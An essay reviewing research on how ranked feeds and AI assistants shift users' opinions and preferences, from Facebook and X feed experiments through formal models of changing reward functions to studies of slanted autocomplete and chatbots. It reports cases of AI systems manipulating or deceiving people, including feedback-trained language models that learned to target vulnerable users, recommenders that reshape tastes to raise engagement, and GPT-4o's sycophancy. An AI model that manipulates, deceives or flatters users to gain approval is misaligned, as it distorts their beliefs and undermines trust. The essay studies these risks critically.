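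Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 presidential election. In the experiment most relevant to ranking, published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for about three months. Their sample included more than 20,000 users on each service. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the services and saw a considerably different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. In a companion experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by roughly a third and also found no effect on attitudes.

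These trials measured behaviour, knowledge and attitudes far more precisely than the earlier ones, so large effects within three months seem unlikely. But Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the trial to limit misinformation about the election, so the users who kept the ranked feed did not have the one Meta normally ran. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but objected that Meta's employees knew what data existed and shaped what the academics could ask for.

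### Experiments on X

Researchers have since found ways to experiment without a company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) as they read them. A language model scored each political post on eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension could move any post that showed at least four of them.

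In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The extension left everyone's feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added extra ones to another's, while comparison groups saw their usual feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The first group also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and the second felt more so, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

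The researchers equate a change of this size with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity, but that comparison makes the result sound more certain than it is. The margin of error for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The last survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

The trial measured behaviour as well as attitudes and emotions. The researchers found no significant difference in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things, though a larger sample might have revealed small differences. A company that monitored only engagement could easily have missed that its users' feelings about their fellow citizens were changing. Most users would not have reported this change either. Asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% said they had noticed nothing,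 and others guessed at changes that had not taken place.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In 2023, users could choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers asked 4,965 active American users which feed they had been using, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This gave the researchers two experiments, one on switching the ranking on and the other on switching it off.

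Among users of the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all such questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the two parties did not change. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents.

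Most of these outcomes are attitudes, and some are beliefs. The question about priorities comes closer to a preference, because participants had to rank one policy area above another. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it also changed their behaviour, becoming more likely to follow conservative activists.

People who already used the ranked feed and switched to the chronological one showed no significant change in their political views. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the asymmetry between switching the ranking on and switching it off was the most striking finding (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). But the researchers tested the two changes on different people and did not switch the ranking on for anyone and later off again, so they did not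 directly observe an effect that persisted.

The researchers do have indirect evidence from the new accounts people followed after switching to the ranked feed. With those accounts, their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Anyone who then turned the ranking off would have kept seeing many of the accounts it had introduced. This might also explain why deactivating Facebook affected opinions in 2018 while a chronological feed had no detectable effect in 2020, since only deactivation stops people from seeing posts from accounts they already follow.

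The other explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, and the people who had done so were older, better educated and heavier users of X. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits like a desire for control. People who want to control their own feed may react more strongly when an algorithm takes it over.

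If the researchers are right about the mechanism, it supports Sunstein's worry that the choices a person makes from today's feed determine what she can choose from tomorrow's. But following an account is more deliberate than pausing over a clip, and a defender of X could compare the ranking to the magazine that introduced its reader to Madagascar. In both cases, someone saw something she had not asked for and wanted more of it. A critic who objects to only one has to address how each publisher selects what it shows and whether readers know how it does so.

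### Small effects and missing ones

The case that feeds change people little is stronger than most public discussion suggests. On this view, feeds mostly give people what they would have found anyway. In the largest trials to measure political attitudes, three months without ranking had no detectable effect on those attitudes, and seven weeks of X's ranking did not change party loyalties. Some of the older evidence for large effects has also weakened. Milli and colleagues recount later studies which found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not step by step through recommendations as many people had believed. These viewers may already have been looking for such material.

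One reply is that the Meta trials may have started too late. By 2020, most participants had been using a ranked feed for years. If it had already changed their opinions, and they already followed the accounts it favoured, three months without it might make no difference. The trials would then show that the effects are hard to undo, which is worse than if they were small. The results from X fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. A related reply is that three months is short, since a person's politics may take years to change. Twitter was able to look for such slow effects, because when it introduced ranking in 2016 it kept about 1% of its users, chosen at random, on a chronological feed, and that group was still in place in 2020. But *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022), which analysed the group, measured how far ranking spread politicians' tweets,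 not whether it changed users' opinions.

The collective effects of ranking are harder still to measure. If a ranking rewards angry posts, people who want an audience will learn to write more of them, and these will appear in everyone's feed, including the chronological ones. Suppose that angry posts would make up 10% of what people saw without ranking, and that ranking raises their share to 20% in chronological feeds and 25% in ranked ones. A trial that moves a few thousand users from one feed to the other will find a difference of 5 percentage points, although ranking has added 15. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the Meta trials and admit that it applies to their own audit.

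The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish that the missing effects are large or even harmful. Collective effects can also cancel out, as when an angry campaign on one side provokes a better-organised one on the other. A null result is not by itself evidence of damage that the researchers could not observe. A better test would compare whole communities. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin did this in 2022, using data from the years when Facebook was opening to one American college after another, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. However, Facebook had no ranked feed for most of that period, so their result is about social media in general.

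There is also much less evidence about everyday tastes than about politics. Researchers studied elections and partisan hostility because those seemed urgent, and the results may not carry over to a viewer's liking for comedies. People usually have firmer views about their party than about what to watch tonight, so a feed might well change their tastes more easily than their votes. The trial on X offers a little evidence against this. Entertainment accounts supplied about 52% of the posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological one, yet Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in the share of entertainment accounts people followed after switching to the ranked feed. But people can come to enjoy something without following anyone who posts it, and seven weeks may be too short for a new taste to form.

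## Why a system trained to satisfy users may gain by changing them (2019–2026)

A feed can change its users by accident, but its training may also reward it for changing them. Suppose a video service has 300 good comedies and 20 good documentaries, and trains its recommender to give each subscriber as many satisfying evenings as possible over a year. A subscriber who wants a documentary every night will run out in three weeks. If the recommender could spend a month teaching her to love comedies, she would be satisfied for most of the year and its score would be far higher. Training pushes the recommender towards whatever earned a high score, whether that was matching her tastes or changing them.

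A system has an influence incentive when changing its users helps it meet its training objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought this idea to a wide audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He suggested that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable, because it is easier to choose items that predictable people will click.

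How much the incentive to change users matters depends partly on whether training takes later responses into account. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, meaning that training scores each recommendation by the immediate response to it. YouTube, Meta and others have also worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which scores a whole sequence of recommendations together. This kind of training can favor recommendations that lower a user's satisfaction this month but raise it more later, so it may reward a month spent changing the user's taste.

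### Simulated users

Most of the evidence that systems will act on this incentive comes from simulations. Researchers can't observe real users' preferences directly, so they simulate users whose preferences change according to known rules. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, a recommender learned to polarise simulated readers of political news with its early recommendations, which made its later ones succeed more reliably.

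Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built a more detailed simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user's taste and each item's character are represented as angles on a circle, and the closer the two angles, the more the user values the item. The users start with tastes near 130°. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one. Her taste then tends to shift toward tastes she expects the recommender to serve well, an assumption the researchers took from a model in economics. They also made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near certain angles, so a recommender could expect more engagement from anyone it moved there.

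The recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a myopic one. It achieved this by moving users away from their original tastes and into one small region of the circle. When the researchers scored the same choices by the users' original preferences, the result fell to −0.08, or essentially no value. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction but less far, and its choices scored 1.99 by their original preferences.

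The researchers trained another recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. Its objective gave equal weight to engagement, to the items' value under users' original preferences, and to their value under the preferences users would have developed after seeing random recommendations. Its choices scored 6.21 by users' original preferences, but its engagement fell to 5.28, 30% below the unpenalised system's. The researchers call this reduction slight, though few companies would agree.

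A company would also have to estimate its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,500 histories of what simulated users had seen and chosen, to predict how their tastes would develop under different recommenders. An auditor relying on the model would have correctly chosen the penalised system over the unpenalised one, but would have overrated the unpenalised one. The model estimated that its choices were worth 1.28 by users' original preferences, when the true figure was −0.08.

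These results show that a recommender can find and exploit an incentive to influence users. They don't show how often real recommenders do so, because the researchers simulated users whose tastes would change and a setting in which changing them would benefit the recommender. The researchers acknowledge that not every real setting is like this, and that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users did not have. The trials on Facebook and X don't show how often it happens either, because none of them compared a recommender that plans ahead with one that doesn't.

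Training language models on users' approval can create a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while treating the others properly. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

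These models were small by 2026 standards, so the experiment is poor evidence of how today's assistants behave. Still, the result about the 2% shows the risk of testing an assistant on typical users, since such a test would have found little wrong. The experiment also mixes different kinds of influence. A user may rate a model highly because it falsely reports that it has booked her flight, but this changes only her beliefs. A model that encourages her to want more of its company may have changed her preferences.

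### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In all these cases, people score a system that can change their standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) developed a general model of this situation by modifying a standard one, the Markov Decision Process. In the standard model, a system repeatedly chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the result. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

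In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, the person who does the scoring can change too. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of mind of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person's state of mind is θ, leads to state s′ and state of mind θ′
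- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person would give this step if her state of mind were θ

A state of mind here includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad definition because the methods developers use to learn what people want can't reliably separate these influences. The drawback is that someone who no longer wants breakfast because she has just eaten may appear to have changed her reward function.

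Which policy a person considers best can depend on their state of mind. If no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, the model is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which standards count.

The paper's main example is Bob, who is not a conspiracy theorist but could become one. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. The content makes him a believer, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original views. He scores each action as follows:

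| Bob's state of mind | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he became a believer, while Bob the believer always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. Each would reject the policy the other thinks best, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

One natural approach is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time. If θ_t is his state of mind at step t, the objective is the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) over all the steps. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Suppose that Bob starts with his original views. The first piece of content scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and each later piece scores 100, because the believer does. The totals are:

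| Horizon | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| One step | −100 | 10 |
| Two steps | 0 | 20 |
| Three steps | 100 | 30 |

The system does best by leaving Bob alone if there are one or two steps, but with three it does best by converting him, and no mixture of the two actions scores higher. Each further step adds 100 to the total for converting him and 10 to the total for leaving him alone. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use something close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment.

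Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, assuming that the system's actions have deterministic effects and that a change of mind is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it could without changing her, every optimal policy changes her over a long enough horizon. This holds however large the initial loss of reward is, because the steady gain eventually outweighs it.

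Comparing real-time rewards assumes that Bob uses the same scale before and after he becomes a believer. Without that assumption, the fact that he gives 100 to his new life and only 10 to his old one doesn't show that he is better off. Pettigrew's method of averaging past and future selves has the same problem. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the assumption leads to an odd result. A person at first gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence changes her so that she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She prefers to be left alone in both states, yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective favours influence only because it makes her give higher marks to both options.

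The original Bob might try to protect himself by scoring the content at −1,000 instead of −100. That would delay the point at which the system gains from converting him, but the believer could respond by raising his own scores, and neither has a reason to stop.

### Holding Bob to his first preferences

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences seems safer, because the system can't raise its score by changing them. The objective is then the sum of R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where θ_0 is his initial state of mind. If he starts with his original views, three steps of doing nothing score 30 and three steps of conspiracy content score −300, so the system does nothing.

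But suppose Bob is already a believer when the developers record his preferences. Three steps of conspiracy content now earn 300, and doing nothing earns −300. If he later returned to his original views by chance and wanted the content to stop, the system would still score higher by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months might not fix this, because he would ask for more conspiracy content as long as the system had kept him a believer.

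An assistant that judges outcomes by a user's initial preferences can also push the user away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always longed to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition will urge him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and loses 10 points at every step by his own current standards. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses the standards of his earlier self, who would have been delighted.

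### How far ahead a system should look

Bob is safe from a system that uses real-time reward and looks only one or two steps ahead, which suggests that developers should keep their systems myopic to remove some incentives for influence. With a short horizon, influencing users may not increase the system's reward, as in Bob's case. A short horizon can also prevent a system from learning some forms of influence, because it can't learn a ten-step strategy from five-step episodes.

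Some influence, however, benefits the system immediately. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader trust the service less afterward. A myopic system optimizes only for the click, while one with a longer horizon also accounts for the lost trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons, and Carroll and colleagues report that it worked. But a longer horizon may also reward a system for cultivating compulsive viewing, which takes time to establish. They describe this case as hypothetical and say that nobody yet knows whether real recommenders learn such strategies.

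Developers may also think that a system is myopic when it isn't. David Krueger and colleagues argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a training process can reveal the benefits of influence to a system that was supposed to ignore the future. YouTube shows how this might happen. In 2016, it chose recommendations one at a time but scored them by how long the whole viewing session lasted. A video that made people want to keep watching would therefore get credit for what they watched afterwards.

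### Eight objectives

If no horizon is safe, designers might do better to change whose preferences they use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, assuming for all of them that the designer cares only about the user and already knows how the user would judge everything in each state of mind. In the table, Bob starts with his original views unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What it recommends for Bob | Main flaw |
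|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Convert him, if there are at least three steps | Rewards turning people into those who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Convert him, even if there is only one step | Ignores the objections of everyone he was before |
| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he starts as one | Can lock preferences in, and can make people miserable, as with Derek |
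| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had by then if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone | Can't help him outgrow his likely future views, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system must not alter how his preferences develop | Leave him alone | Rules out good influence as well as bad, and often allows little action |
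| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he starts as one | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that somebody has selected as correct | Depends on which Bob they selected | Somebody has to make the selection, and the system may still push him away from it |
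| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind he could reach | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10, because the converted Bob judges the conversion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual training of language models resembles this objective, since people judge an answer after it has affected them. That would help to explain sycophancy. The resemblance is loose, and they also list this training under myopic reward because it typically scores one answer at a time.

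The 2022 simulation used the natural shifts objective, with random recommendations representing what would happen without a system. The staff of a video service would be using privileged reward if they decided that the version of a viewer who loves documentaries is the real one. Sunstein's critics would ask who authorised the staff to make that decision.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". The system may influence a person only through a policy that the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it must choose a Pareto-efficient one, meaning one that can't be improved for any state of mind without making it worse for another.

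For Bob, this leaves only inaction. Over three steps, the original Bob gives doing nothing a score of 30. He gives any plan that includes conspiracy content at most −80, because one piece scores −100 and the other two steps can add only 20, so he vetoes every such plan. The believer gives inaction −300, but neither he nor any other version of Bob can veto it, because the test compares each plan with inaction, which can't be worse than itself. The more states of mind a person could reach, the more of them can block an action. On a social network, where people might come to hold almost any view, some possible future version of a user will object to nearly any action.

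ParetoUD recommends the default in four of the paper's five worked examples. In the fifth, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. This passes ParetoUD because he would rather drink two units than one, whatever target he might have. But he is now anxious and still misses his target, and his score by his own current standards falls from −1 to −5. Approval under every target he might have therefore doesn't guarantee that he will be content with his life.

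Carroll and colleagues say that if no action passes the test, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. That advice is reasonable for an assistant that people could easily do without, but it is less helpful to a company that already runs a feed, because the feed has to show users something.

### The same numbers with a different story

Bob's case seems easy because most people think conspiracy theories are bad for him. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition by using the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Exercise energises her, and she then rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and won't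 want it to.

Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. Yet the two cases have the same number of states and actions, the same probabilities and the same rewards, so any formula that uses only this information must treat them alike. If it is right to change Diana and wrong to change Bob, every such formula gets one case wrong. A designer could write a separate rule for each case, but a general assistant will meet thousands of situations that nobody has considered.

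An ordinary Markov Decision Process can treat Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world. Carroll and colleagues prove that this works for any of their objectives that scores whole histories, as long as the model's states record everything that has happened so far. But a designer has to choose the objective before she can do the conversion, so the conversion doesn't help her decide which version of Bob should count.

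One objection is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she knows what she is like after work, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his politics. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the cases, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. They also admit that their model can't directly represent second-order preferences. The original Bob can object to seeing conspiracy content, but he can't specify that he would accept the same opinions if he reached them by reading both sides. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change from one state of mind to another.

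That would be an improvement, and it might settle Diana's case if she approves of the change both when she is tired and when she is energised. It would not settle Bob's, because once he believes, he may think that excellent evidence converted him. It also would not show whether the company had any right to try to convert him, which depends on what the company told him, what he agreed to and what else he could have used, not on how much he liked the result. An official who sets pollution rules by asking people what clean air is worth to them has a similar difficulty, because their answers depend partly on the rules.

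Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. They point out that people help friends whose preferences are changing, and usually do so acceptably without a theory of which version of the person to serve. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a friend who gets it wrong usually hears about it and doesn't earn more by making someone easier to please.

### Limiting how far preferences may move

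Kanwal and Tran build on this work, but they expect that ParetoUD would usually recommend inaction in real situations. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and think designers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their proposal is a formal sketch that they have not tested on real or simulated users.

The model represents a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates the algorithm's actions from the design of the interface, so that engineers can distinguish the effects of a recommendation from those of an autoplay button. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within five limits. It should not create lasting conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values. The person she becomes should endorse how things went. The system should not change her preferences too much or too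 fast. It should not make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on factual error separates Bob's case from Diana's in this model. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob breaks the limit even if he is grateful afterwards, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. But the limit excludes moral disagreement by design, and it barely restricts changes in taste, because someone can come to prefer comedies without believing anything false.

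Two of the other limits would do little to protect Bob, because once he is a wholehearted believer he feels no inner conflict and endorses what happened to him. Requiring people to approve at the end has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have produced the approval. When a system changes someone's tastes without misleading her, most of the protection has to come from the limit on how far it may shift those tastes.

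That limit works by comparison with a baseline policy, π_0, which stands for how the person's preferences would have developed otherwise. If π is the policy that the system actually follows, the gap between them at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t])

Here θ_t is the person's preferences alone, E_π[θ_t] is their average at time t under the system's policy, and d is the distance between the two averages. The distances must add up to no more than B, and none may exceed δ_max.

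Suppose a viewer's taste is a number from 0, for only documentaries, to 100, for only comedies. She starts at 50 and would stay there under the baseline. The service's feed moves her to 53, 56 and 59 over three months, so the gaps from the baseline are 3, 6 and 9, which add up to 18. If B is 20 and δ_max is 10, the feed is within both limits. If her taste then stays at 59 for a fourth month, the total rises to 27 and the feed exceeds the budget, because a lasting change is counted again every month.

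The formula also has two faults. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to control the speed of change, but it limits how far the viewer may be from the baseline at any time. A feed could move her from 50 to 59 in one month without exceeding it. And because the formula compares averages, it can miss influence that pushes people in opposite directions. If a feed gave every such viewer an even chance of ending up at 0 or 100, the average would still be 50 and the measured gap would be zero. Designers could probably fix both faults by limiting the change from month to month and comparing the full range of outcomes.

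Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it may sometimes be minimal intervention, but that a tutoring system should perhaps be compared with a human tutor, who is supposed to change her pupils. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, because leaving those preferences alone may do more harm than changing them. Whoever sets the baseline therefore has to judge which preferences should be left alone, much as Sunstein had to judge which ones a government may override. Even a baseline of no intervention needs a starting point, and if that is the viewer's current tastes, it includes any effect that years of using the service's home screen have already had on them.

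The choice of baseline can decide whether a feed passes. Suppose the viewer would drift to 70 if she saw random selections from a catalogue made up mostly of comedies, but would stay at 50 if an editor gave her a balanced schedule. The service's feed takes her to 62. That is 8 points closer to documentaries than the random selections would take her, which is within the maximum of 10, but 12 points closer to comedies than she would be with the editor's schedule, which exceeds it. A service that could pick its own baseline could therefore pass the test without changing what it shows her.

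## What assistants do to their users in everyday conversation (2023–2026)

People often turn to an assistant before they have made up their minds. They ask it to help with a paragraph, explain a policy or judge who was right in a quarrel, and its response may affect what they then think and want. Researchers have tested this on real people since 2023, mostly in experiments that took less than an hour. Nearly all of these measured opinions, but a few came closer to measuring wants, including the wish to keep using the assistant.

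### Suggestions that appear while people write

Many email programs and word processors offer to finish a sentence as the user types. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues built an editor that does this and asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw a suggested continuation whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to defend social media in one group and criticise it in the other.

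People were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for social media when their suggestions favoured it, and about twice as likely to argue against it when their suggestions criticised it. Laziness explains part of this, since the effect was larger among people who rushed, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the group with favourable suggestions said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. These effects on opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable suggestions and 0.19 for the critical ones.

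Most participants did not notice the slant. Among those whose own view the suggestions contradicted, only 30% disagreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those who already agreed with the suggestions.

The researchers waited until afterwards to ask participants what they had thought before they started, because stating an opinion beforehand can commit a person to it. The answers differed between the groups by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants had been assigned to groups at random, so the groups' real earlier opinions should have been about the same. The suggestions had apparently changed how people remembered their earlier opinions, which would make users' own reports a poor measure of whether an assistant has changed them.

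A second pair of experiments, published by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others in 2026, dealt with this by asking people in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted as well. This result is less secure, because these people chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with.

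In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions shifted their opinions towards the slant, while the control group's opinions did not change. Warning some participants in advance that the tool was biased, or telling others straight afterwards, made no measurable difference.

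Warnings may work better when they give people a motive to resist. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on 2,144 Americans in the winter of 2025–26. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who believed it was biased against their party, although it was openly arguing with them under instructions to persuade.

It isn't clear why the suggestions work. Perhaps they determine what a writer thinks about next. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, compares this to how newspapers influence which issues the public considers important. Writers in the study took up a suggested framing and reworked it with their own tone and experiences until it looked like their own idea. The study was not designed to establish cause. Williams-Ceci mentions this kind of explanation alongside two others, that people may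 adjust their stated attitude to match what they have written, or that they may infer what they think from what they find themselves writing.

The difference between these explanations matters morally. If slanted suggestions only bring one side's arguments to mind, the writer still weighs reasons, though from an incomplete set. If she changes her view to fit words a program suggested, she has hardly weighed reasons at all, and the influence is closer to manipulation in the ordinary sense.

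These experiments measured attitudes, not wants. The two are hard to separate in a question about the death penalty, because someone's support for it depends on both what she believes it achieves and what she wants the state to do, so a change in her rating could come from either. Nobody followed up with the participants, so the shifts may have faded within days.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured which text users preferred, but not whether their preferences changed. The researchers had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, then asked 11,091 readers what the writers were like, without telling them which paragraphs were AI-assisted. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they had AI help. They objected to many of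 these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after the researchers made them aware of the problem.

These writers resemble the viewer who watches comedies and wishes she didn't. The researchers also used their data to train models that reduced the distortions people minded, but users accepted these models' text less often.

The writers' choice also affects other people. A further 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and AI writing persuaded them more when it distorted more. Elster's complaint about treating votes like purchases applies here. A writer who picks the more forceful paragraph may think she is only choosing how to express herself, but if many people do this, everyone else will think the public is more opinionated than it is.

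### Advice with a hidden slant

People also ask assistants directly about politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, chat freely with a version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a third group used a neutral version. The researchers disclosed this only at the end.

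In one task, participants rated policies that few of them knew much about, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They then questioned the model and rated the policies again. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favourable to conservative policies than Democrats who talked to the neutral one, and members of both parties became less favourable to liberal policies.

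The liberal model, however, won no more support for liberal policies than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved supporters of both parties in that direction. The neutral model had declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard test of political leanings. It may only have explained policies that people had not thought about. Still, it changed users' views without any deliberate slant, which complicates using such a model as the baseline for measuring influence.

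In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a division, discussed the model's comments on it and then made a final decision. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to safety. Republicans who consulted the liberal model moved 6.6 points out of safety, mostly into education.

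Setting a budget means ranking some services above others, so this task comes closer than an opinion survey to measuring preferences. But it can't show whether participants came to care more about safety or only came to believe that policing prevents more crime. The money was also imaginary, and participants made their decisions right after the conversation.

Almost half the participants asked the model what it thought of their budget, but they did not ask for a slanted opinion. About 54% of those with a slanted model recognised the slant. The researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

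The slanted models emphasised different things from the neutral one but did not use noticeably different persuasion techniques. The conservative model's answers dwelt on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's on equality and vulnerable residents. All of these are real considerations for a mayor. Because the slant lay in what the model brought up, a participant could have weighed every point carefully and still reached the conclusion the hidden instructions favoured. Defining manipulation only as influence that bypasses reasoning could easily exclude this kind of slant.

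### Flattery

An assistant may also slant its answers towards what the user already thinks, even when nobody has told it to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

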